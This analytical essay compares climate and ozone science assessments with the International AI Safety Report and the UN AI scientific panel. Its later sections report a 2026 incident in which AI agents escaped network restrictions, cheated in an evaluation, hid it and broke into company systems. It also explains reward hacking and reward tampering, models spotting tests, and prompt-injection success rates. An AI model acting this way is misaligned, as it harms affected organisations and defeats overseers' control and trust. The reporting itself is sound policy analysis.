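The IPCC often gets credit for the climate treaties. For example, *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* says the IPCC "underpinned" the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The order of events seems to support this.

| Assessment | Finding on the human role in warming | What governments did next |
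|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Observed warming could be largely natural | 1992: UN climate convention, with no binding cuts |
| 1995 | "Discernible human influence" on the climate | 1997: Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for developed countries |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most recent warming | 2005: Kyoto Protocol takes effect without the United States |
| 2007 | "Very likely" | 2009: Copenhagen summit fails to produce a treaty |
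| 2013 | "Extremely likely" that people caused most of it | 2015: Paris Agreement, in which countries set their own targets |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet | 2023: first global stocktake, but no new treaty |

The 1990 report came before the climate treaty, but that order alone does not show that the report caused it. In December 1988, the UN General Assembly had already asked the new panel to consider what a climate convention might contain. Governments' interest in a treaty therefore helped produce the report, and the report also added to that interest.

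The 1990 report probably helped the talks on the convention, which began a few months later, because delegates could start from a common account of the problem. According to the report's calculations, stabilising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would require immediate emission cuts of more than 60%. In 1992, governments adopted stabilisation as the convention's objective but did not commit themselves to cuts of that size.

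Stronger evidence did not lead to stronger commitments in the climate treaties. Governments agreed to Kyoto's binding targets when the IPCC had found only a discernible human influence on the climate. The evidence was much firmer by the time of the Paris Agreement, but countries have no legal duty to meet the targets they set under it. Paris covers almost every country, however, while Kyoto's targets covered only developed ones. Politics explains this trade-off between binding targets and wide coverage better than science does. The United States refused to ratify Kyoto partly because it set no targets for China and other developing countries.

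Negotiations also influence the science. *The Politics of Approval* points out that researchers had paid little attention to a 1.5°C limit before governments put it in the Paris Agreement. The governments then invited the IPCC to study it, and research on it grew quickly. Similarly, negotiators wrote forests into the Kyoto Protocol for political and economic reasons, and an IPCC report in 2000 then supplied methods for counting the carbon that forests absorb.

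The IPCC published its report on 1.5°C in October 2018, after governments had approved the summary line by line. The United States asked for a note in the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. That December, at the UN climate summit in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the summit "welcome" the report. De Pryck explains that they worried others would use it to call for stronger action. The summit eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" instead.

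This dispute shows that IPCC approval guarantees little. All four governments were IPCC members and had allowed the summary to be approved two months earlier. They could accept its findings as an account of the research and still oppose a single verb that might have brought those findings closer to a commitment.

### The ozone treaties came before certainty

Governments acted faster on ozone than on climate, and with less evidence. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone.

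In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Nobody had predicted such a hole. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others thought air currents or the solar cycle might explain it.

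Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the ozone hole. It required developed countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. A research aircraft was flying through the ozone hole that month, and its measurements gave the first strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. In March 1988, an international panel of scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause. The negotiators had relied mostly on models that predicted a gradual global loss of ozone, which nobody had yet clearly measured.

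Because its negotiators expected the science to change, the treaty requires members to review the limits at least every four years in light of new scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments. Members can then tighten the limits on substances already in the treaty, and the new limits bind all members without another round of ratification. In 1990, after the first of these assessments, members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for developed countries. The 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would recover to its 1980 level by about 2066.

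Here too, the order of events does not prove that the assessments caused what followed. They showed that a 50% cut would not be enough, but industry was also changing its position. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988, within weeks of the scientists' report, that it would stop making them. The timing is fairly good evidence that the report influenced DuPont, but by then the company also expected to sell the replacements.

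### Why CFCs were easier to limit

CFCs were useful but replaceable. Spray-can makers could switch to other gases quite cheaply, and many American ones had done so in the 1970s. Substitutes for refrigeration were further off. DuPont had stopped researching them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, but said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market. The treaty created that market, and governments could agree to it before every substitute existed because they had good reason to believe that companies could develop them.

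Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could therefore negotiate with a handful of firms and check compliance with simple arithmetic:

consumption = production + imports − exports

There is no comparably short list for greenhouse gases, which come from power stations, cars, farms and forests in every country.

Trade measures made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and restrictions on exports and on products such as refrigerators followed. A company could no longer escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-member and selling to members from there. A country outside the treaty also risked losing its suppliers, and this risk grew as more countries joined.

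Some countries joined for financial reasons when the threat alone might not have persuaded them. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to cover their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The limits also made financial sense for some rich countries. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than the limits would cost, even if no other country acted.

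Some of the replacements, called HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed in 2016 to cut these too, which was easier because the treaty's fund, trade rules and expert panels already existed.

### When assessments have influence

Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson compared assessments of climate change, acid rain and other problems in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). They concluded that an assessment's influence comes largely from the process of making it, not just from the finished report. People are more likely to find an assessment credible, relevant and legitimate, and so to use it, if they helped choose the questions and trust the people who answered them.

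Besides its scientific panel, the Montreal Protocol has a panel on technology and economics, whose members have included engineers from companies that used CFCs. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that this panel was crucial to the later cuts. Its members knew which uses industry could give up and how soon, and they could take new ideas back to their own firms. Electronics companies, for example, found that they could clean circuit boards without CFCs or skip the cleaning altogether. Diplomats can decide on a cut much more easily when they hear that it is practical as well as necessary.

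The IPCC also assesses solutions, but its findings do not reach everyone who makes decisions. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports that British legislators had missed one of the sixth assessment's main messages. Their government had approved that message line by line, but the officials at approval sessions are rarely the politicians who vote on laws.

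The IPCC's 2007 mitigation report contained a table, later known as the Bali Box, that showed how rich and poor countries might share emission cuts. In one scenario, developed countries would cut their emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. At the climate summit in Bali that year, delegates argued over these figures, left them out of the decision and cited the relevant pages in a footnote. The Politics of Approval treats the episode as evidence that IPCC findings shape negotiations even when governments reject them.

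In 2015, a Dutch court relied on the 25–40% range that the diplomats had left out when it ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% by 2020. The country's supreme court upheld the order in 2019. The range came from the Bali Box, which was in a chapter of the report, so governments had accepted it but never approved it line by line.

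## The International AI Safety Report: an assessment led by a chair and backed by governments

The British officials who set up the International AI Safety Report modeled it partly on the IPCC but left out line-by-line approval by governments. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides what goes in. The team can therefore write a new edition in about a year. However, no government has agreed to the findings, so governments can ignore them more easily than those in an IPCC summary.

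### From the Bletchley summit to a regular report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments asked for a scientific account of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the work. According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, the project began as the "State of the Science" report and became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The UK government cited the IPCC as an inspiration when it announced the report's guiding principles.

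Britain had planned to publish the full version by the end of 2024. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, it came out in January 2025, after an interim version in May 2024.

| Publication | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris summit |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and their risks |
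| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi summit |

Britain still supports the report. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the other five work at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the copyright. The government does not seem to have published what its support costs.

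The secretariat advises the chair on which writers to appoint, collects comments from other governments' advisers and coordinates the edits. British officials therefore probably see more of the drafting than officials from any other country, although, like the others, they have no formal power over the text.

### What governments can change

In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedures. These formally covered only the first report, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe much the same process:

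1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. Outside specialists review early drafts.
3. The expert advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft.
4. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they think appropriate.
5. The advisory panel sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree can ask for a footnote or an appendix that records their view.

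Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the advisory panel. Members can point out errors, missing studies or misleading emphasis, but they cannot delete a finding, replace an author or stop publication. If members disagree, the chair and secretariat look for a consensus. If they cannot find one, the chair decides.

The International AI Safety Report works very differently from the IPCC, where a few determined delegations can weaken a sentence that everyone else accepts. Saudi Arabia is represented in both, but its adviser on the AI panel can insist on at most a footnote.

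Some advisers are not government officials. In July 2025, Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony, and China's and India's were academics. A comment from an adviser may therefore be a personal scientific judgement rather than a government position. Advisers are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), for example, summarises the findings and names the country's adviser, Liming Zhu of the national science agency.

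Press releases describe the report as "backed" by these countries, but according to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or even those of the chair. A diplomat therefore cannot tell a colleague from Brazil or Kenya that their government has accepted a particular sentence.

### How the report records disagreement

The procedures require the writers to show where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Most disagreements between researchers go into the main text. The 2026 summary reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI destroys, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. It does not give the number of economists who hold each view, so a finance minister reading it cannot tell whether one side is a small minority.

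The International AI Safety Report uses four OECD scenarios for the future of AI, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. This avoids the need to agree on a single forecast and lets a government plan around whichever scenario suits it.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but avoiding them is harder in the chapter on managing risks than in the one on capabilities. According to one heading in the summary, "layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management". A regulator could reasonably take that as advice to require several safeguards instead of one.

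### The 2026 edition

For this edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers, and more than 100 experts contributed. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, and addresses three questions.

Bengio and colleagues assessed what AI systems can do and how that might change by 2030. They found rapid progress, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision. They called performance "jagged" because systems that could answer expert science questions still failed at simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture.

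**What emerging risks do they pose?** The edition covers eight:

- malicious use: scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control
- effects on society: changes in the labour market and weaker human autonomy

**How can people manage the risks, and how well do the methods work?** Safeguards had improved, but users could still sometimes get around them, for example by splitting a harmful request into smaller steps. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most of these efforts were voluntary.

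The 2025 edition had a wider scope, which included bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. The research gap was close to what developing countries later complained about in Geneva, so dropping it probably made the report less relevant to them. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw still called fair access to computing power and data essential.

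### Two findings from the studies to the summary

The first finding concerns how long a task AI can complete by itself. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on programming and research tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

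Bengio's team described this progress in three ways within four months. The first Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) contains the first description. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an article published the same day, contains the second.

| Publication | Earlier length | Later length | Success rate |
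|---|---|---|---|
| First Key Update | 18 minutes | Over 2 hours | 50% |
| Article | About 40 minutes | Over 2 hours | 50% |
| 2026 edition | Under 10 minutes | About 30 minutes | "Reliably" |

The Key Update implies almost sevenfold growth and the article only about threefold, because the Key Update looks back over a year and the article starts in January 2025. The 2026 edition probably uses METR's stricter measure, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which would explain why the figure fell from two hours to 30 minutes even though AI did not get worse.

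All three versions are defensible, but a delegate who had read only the summaries could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The IPCC requires its authors to use words with fixed numerical meanings, and such a meaning would have made "reliably" clearer. The figure is also now badly out of date. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

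The second finding, on biological weapons, began with companies' tests of their own models. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards. OpenAI, for example, took precautions with GPT-5 because it could not rule out that the model might help someone make a biological weapon.

The first Key Update reported that multiple leading developers had added safeguards as a precaution. The 2026 edition said that companies had done so after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that their models could meaningfully help novices build a weapon. This wording preserves an important distinction, because the companies had not shown that their models could provide such help. It is also still unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would hold a novice back.

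The second Key Update specified that the testing was internal. The 2026 summary leaves this out, so a reader may not realise that the companies were testing their own products.

### The Key Updates and events since February 2026

Bengio introduced the Key Updates because a yearly report could not keep up with AI, which was changing within months, sometimes weeks. The PR Newswire release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) gives the same reason. The updates are short and cover only a few subjects.

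No further Key Update seems to have appeared between February and early December 2026. The 2026 edition uses evidence from before December 2025, so it is now about a year behind. It reports that AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of six problems. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu have since announced perfect scores.

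Bengio and colleagues had also described a future in which AI speeds up progress by helping with AI research. This has already begun in at least one company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

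Later events complicated the statement on loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain control, and wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN scientific panel published a brief on the incident in September. In the announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

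The UN panel defines loss of control more loosely, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. People did stop the agents in this case, so the incident does not directly contradict the February statement. But the statement is now much less reassuring, and a government that reads only the safety report will not know why.

Researchers have continued to use the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) combines research proposals from the report and similar documents, and its steering committee included researchers from both China and the United States. This is only modest evidence of the report's influence, because committee members Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also contributed to the report.

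### The United States withdrew its support

The United States supported the first full *International AI Safety Report* but not the 2026 edition. In July 2025, the UK government's list of the report's advisers still included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Both Key Updates that autumn put the number of countries at 30. The 2026 edition lists 29, with only the United States missing.

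Bengio confirmed the change when the report came out, saying that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reasons are unclear, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist who asked about them. The United States had also left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so the decision may have had little to do with the report's contents.

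The 2026 edition uses the phrase "more than 30 countries and international organisations" throughout. This is accurate, since there are 29 countries and three organisations, but it makes the loss easy to miss.

Under IPCC rules, an American refusal could have held up the summary. It did not block this report, because the chair did not need any government's consent. The science probably suffered little, since many of the writers still came from American universities, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. The diplomatic loss is more serious, because most of the leading developers are American and a Chinese or European official can no longer cite the report to Washington as one that the US government supports.

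### Criticisms and replies

Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of AI systems at Delft University of Technology, criticised the first full report within days of its release. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, managers and rules, and that nobody can judge it from the model alone. For example, a chatbot that suggests the wrong drug dose once in a thousand answers may be safe in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription but dangerous in one where nobody does.

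From this, Dobbe concludes that adding technical fixes to a general-purpose model cannot make it safe, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. This goes rather far, because a safeguard in the model can still prevent harm in thousands of settings, even if it does not make each of them safe. But Dobbe is right that a government also needs to know about the setting. Dobbe acknowledges that the 2025 report recognised the need for a system-wide approach, though not in its executive summary.

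Bengio's team seems to have listened. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with Dobbe on finding hazards in whole systems, was one of its core writers. The edition has sections on institutional problems and on helping society withstand failures.

Dobbe also objected that the 2025 report did not explain how the risks were chosen. The 2026 edition does explain its narrower list. It concentrates on frontier risks because the evidence dilemma is worst there, and leaves broader harms to others, including the UN scientific panel. But if Tucker and colleagues are right that the UN panel also favours frontier AI, both assessments could give too little attention to harms such as bias in hiring software.

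The chair's power to choose the writers is another weakness. Nearly all of the 33 writers named in the 2026 edition work in Europe or North America. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing-based Concordia AI, is a clear exception. Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the draft also had staff among the writers, so their reviews were not entirely independent. Bengio, the chair, also has strong views, as his warning to delegates in Geneva showed.

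But the contributors do not all share those views. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could threaten humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such predictions. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. None of the 33 writers listed an AI developer as their employer. These choices make a one-sided report less likely, but they depend on the chair's judgement, and a future chair could choose differently.

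The report also relies on company data, particularly for the newest models. For example, the second Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes a chart of how often attackers can trick AI models with prompt injections, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The results came from a study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, but the chart's source is a document by Anthropic, which sells such models.

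By late 2025, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same chance of success, *p*, and did not affect the others, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.07

A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its model blocks 93% of attacks, although someone with ten tries would get through at least once about half the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how much a company can influence readers' impressions by choosing what to report.

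The International AI Safety Report acknowledges its dependence on company information. It marks company sources with an asterisk in the references and warns that developers have reasons to withhold important information. It also notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes even honestly reported results less reliable. These warnings do not give its writers access to the models or to the companies' internal records. Governments could help more by letting independent researchers test models before release, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does with some developers.

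## The UN scientific panel and how it differs from the IPCC

Governments appointed the 40 members of the UN scientific panel but have no right to edit or approve what the members write. In the IPCC, governments negotiate the summaries sentence by sentence. Even Bengio, who has the final say on the International AI Safety Report, sends drafts to advisers whom governments nominate. The UN panel can therefore publish quickly and include findings that governments dislike, but governments have less reason to feel committed to a report they did not help draft.

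### What resolution 79/325 set up

The panel's founding document is *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly adopted the four-page text without a vote.

Under the resolution, the UN Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The list must balance regions, genders and disciplines, and the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The United States, China and Germany each have two members. Eight members come from African countries, while nearly all of the 2026 International AI Safety Report's writers work in Europe or North America.

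Members serve for three years. They have to produce:

- one summary report a year, which they present at the Global Dialogue
- thematic briefs, which are shorter reports on a single subject, whenever they think these are necessary
- up to two updates a year for the General Assembly, where governments can respond

They also elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. According to the UN, they chose Bengio and Ressa at their first meeting on 3 March 2026.

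The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate, provided the contributions were public.

The exclusion of military AI became stricter during the negotiations. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June draft, used the phrase "non-military domain" to describe only the Global Digital Compact. The draft of 24 June used it to describe the resolution itself instead, and the final text also applies it to the activities of the panel and the Global Dialogue. The first version might have left room for a panel member to assess autonomous weapons, but the final text does not.

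The panel has also applied this limit to some subjects that look civilian. It can assess whether AI makes it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon, but it considers the same question about an army to be outside its mandate, even though the underlying science would be much the same.

### Who should guide the panel

Tony Oweke represented the G77 in UN negotiations on AI before becoming a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations. He recalls that the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, but richer countries opposed even that.

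A country with few AI researchers is unlikely to have anyone on a panel of 40, so a meeting of governments may be its only way to influence the work. Richer countries have plenty of researchers who can contribute as individuals, and they had seen how a few governments can delay the IPCC.

The two sides agreed more easily on protecting the panel from large technology companies and limiting UN staff to administrative and logistical help. Oweke explains that UN agencies with overlapping responsibilities for AI compete for mandates and donations, which can affect their advice.

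The richer countries mostly won the argument about the link, but governments could not agree on an alternative way for the panel to work. The IPCC's plenary, a meeting of all its member governments, sets rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Resolution 79/325 contains very few such rules, so the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write them. Oweke thinks governments accepted a vague text because it was politically convenient.

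Even the agreement about UN staff only partly succeeded. Oweke reports that governments preferred to draw on agencies across the UN for the secretariat and did not want to give it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). ODET now coordinates the secretariat, although several other agencies contribute staff. Three people from the United Nations University help edit and draft the reports. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration.

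The consensus among governments ended when they had to appoint the panel's members. AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) reported that officials announced the names on 4 February. The following week, the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. Euronews (2026) quoted Guterres as saying the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

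The US government objected mainly to the UN having such a role in AI at all, not to the two Americans on the list, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. American opposition could have stopped the appointments in the IPCC, which decides by consensus, but in the General Assembly the majority outvoted the United States. The vote allowed the panel to begin work, but without the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

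### The report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The panel called the report preliminary and left wider consultation with outside experts for later.

Its main warning is that AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

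Safety tests are less reliable. Developers design most tests for their own models and usually decide which results to give to governments. The answers may also have been in a model's training data. The panel compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies test to common standards.

The panel also describes how few countries and companies control AI:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
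|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models. The panel concludes that a country can gain access to AI and still have little control over its standards, safeguards or suitability for local use. For example, in Tigrinya, which has at least seven million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence telling a patient that they have received intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides.

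The report also covers benefits. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients who needed care.

The panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It does not know, for example, whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive. It is also unsure how much AI has raised the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. Companies do not measure AI's use of energy, water and minerals in a standard way, so its full environmental impact is unclear.

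The most awkward gap for governments is the lack of evidence on whether rules and other governance instruments work, as there is still little of it. A minister could accept everything in the report and still not know which law to pass. The panel's mandate forbids it to recommend laws, and on many questions it would have lacked the evidence to do so anyway.

The panel often lists what people could do instead of making recommendations. Its options for narrowing the gap between countries, for example, include national AI safety institutes, joint doctoral programmes and cheaper access to computing power, but it does not rank them or estimate their costs. Guterres went further when he presented the report, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This division lets the scientists describe the problem and leaves the Secretary-General to demand action, though a government that distrusts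 the UN may not see much difference between them.

The report also does not make clear how far the panel's members agree. Ressa described it in Geneva as the minimum that all 40 members could accept, but the disclaimer says that no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer is more believable because the report is almost 60 pages long, but it leaves readers unable to tell which findings had unanimous support.

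Bengio had hinted at the disagreements in May, in a comment published by The Millennium Project (2026), a network of futures researchers. He wrote that the members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power than about hypothetical dangers. He expected the report to mention AI deception but not the possibility that it could lead to a loss of human control. The July report does make that connection, and it warns that people lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems.

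Bengio's comment complicates the complaint by Tucker and colleagues that the report's emphasis on frontier AI mirrors the research interests of its most prominent members. He is the most obvious example of such a member, yet he thought the others were resisting him. Both accounts could be right, since he may have lost some arguments and still had more influence than anyone else. Minutes of the meetings would help settle this, but the panel has not published any.

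### The September brief as a test of speed

Within weeks, the panel had its first chance to respond to an unexpected event. OpenAI had been using AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks on their own, in cybersecurity training and tests. Between May and July 2026, some of these agents got around network restrictions and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. They cheated in an evaluation, tried to hide it and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. METR's investigators reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

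The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded with *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September, about two months after the incident. That is very fast for an international assessment.

The panel could work quickly because others had already investigated. It used METR's findings, earlier research on similar behaviour, and disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face. It had no power to question OpenAI's staff or demand the company's records. Without METR, it would have had to rely mostly on the two companies' accounts of their own failures.

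Working quickly also had drawbacks. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for world leaders' annual gathering at the General Assembly. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Even the press release seems rushed, with the same sentence appearing twice in one quotation.

#### What the panel concluded

In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew an immediate lesson, familiar to security managers, that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals their developers never intended and conceal what they are doing.

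The brief explains two ways this can happen. In **reward hacking**, an agent finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. An agent rewarded for passing a test, for example, may learn to cheat. In **reward tampering**, the agent interferes with the scoring process itself. A more capable agent may be better at both and at hiding the evidence, so people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they could stop more capable ones.

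The panel also pointed out that such failures can cross borders and that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a good argument for shared incident databases. A regulator in Brazil may treat one strange failure as an accident, but the same failure in five countries would be hard to dismiss.

#### What it left open

The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate. It also left open whether today's safeguards would work against agents that could understand and plan around them.

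The panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but did not recommend a policy. It used more dramatic language in its press release, warning that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A diplomat who read only the press release would be more alarmed than one who also read the panel's account of what it did not know.

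#### A failure of the agents or of the company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) sharply criticized the panel two weeks later in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why it had chosen this incident for its first brief and treated it as a new kind of danger. In their view, the incident was a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight that happened to involve AI agents. If developers give a system a fixed goal, close off the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforce the rules, they should expect harmful shortcuts.

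They also objected to the panel's language. The panel said that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. But it also compared the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning, a term from human psychology, and described agents as willingly taking a risk to benefit their group. Salvaggio had made a similar complaint about the July report.

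Tucker and colleagues would rather hold companies liable for the harm they cause, which does not require anyone to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. The panel discussed liability but emphasised the difficulties. A court would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and the losses could be more than one company can pay.

The critics are right that governments can hold OpenAI responsible without settling what goes on inside an AI agent. But they go too far in saying there was no technical failure. OpenAI presumably wanted agents that stayed within their limits, and its training did not produce them. A court would also want to know whether the company could have foreseen this behaviour, so research on misaligned goals could help the people suing it.

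#### How governments responded

The release was well timed to reach governments, because two days later Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The Council deals with war and peace, and the panel cannot study military AI. But the panel had suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

The clearest official response to the incident came from the state of California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit is close to what Tucker, Dignum and Ericson had recommended, though there is no sign that their article or the brief prompted it. The panel showed that it could publish while an incident was still news, but it is much harder to name a government that changed its policy because of what the panel published.

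### The dispute over independence

Governments had agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. AFP identified two of them when the UN announced the list: Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft.

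People who build AI systems are worth including on the panel because they know things that outsiders do not, and engineers from companies that used CFCs were very useful to the Montreal Protocol. But those engineers mainly advised on how to replace a product, while panel members from AI companies may have to judge whether their employers' products are safe. The limit of two members per affiliation stops one company from dominating the panel, but it does not limit how many members come from the industry as a whole.

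Members who do not work for technology companies can also have interests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer forms of AI. Such an organisation may find it easier to raise money when people are worried about losing control of AI. This does not make his warnings wrong, but readers should be able to see such interests alongside any shares or salaries that other members have.

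The UN may already have this information. Under resolution 79/325, candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated and keep the information up to date if they join the panel. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and outsiders have not seen them.

Other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest differently, as Tucker and colleagues explained in July. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish individual declarations and create a committee that can exclude members from work in which they have an interest. The committee may matter more than publication, because disclosure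 alone does not determine how a conflict should be handled.

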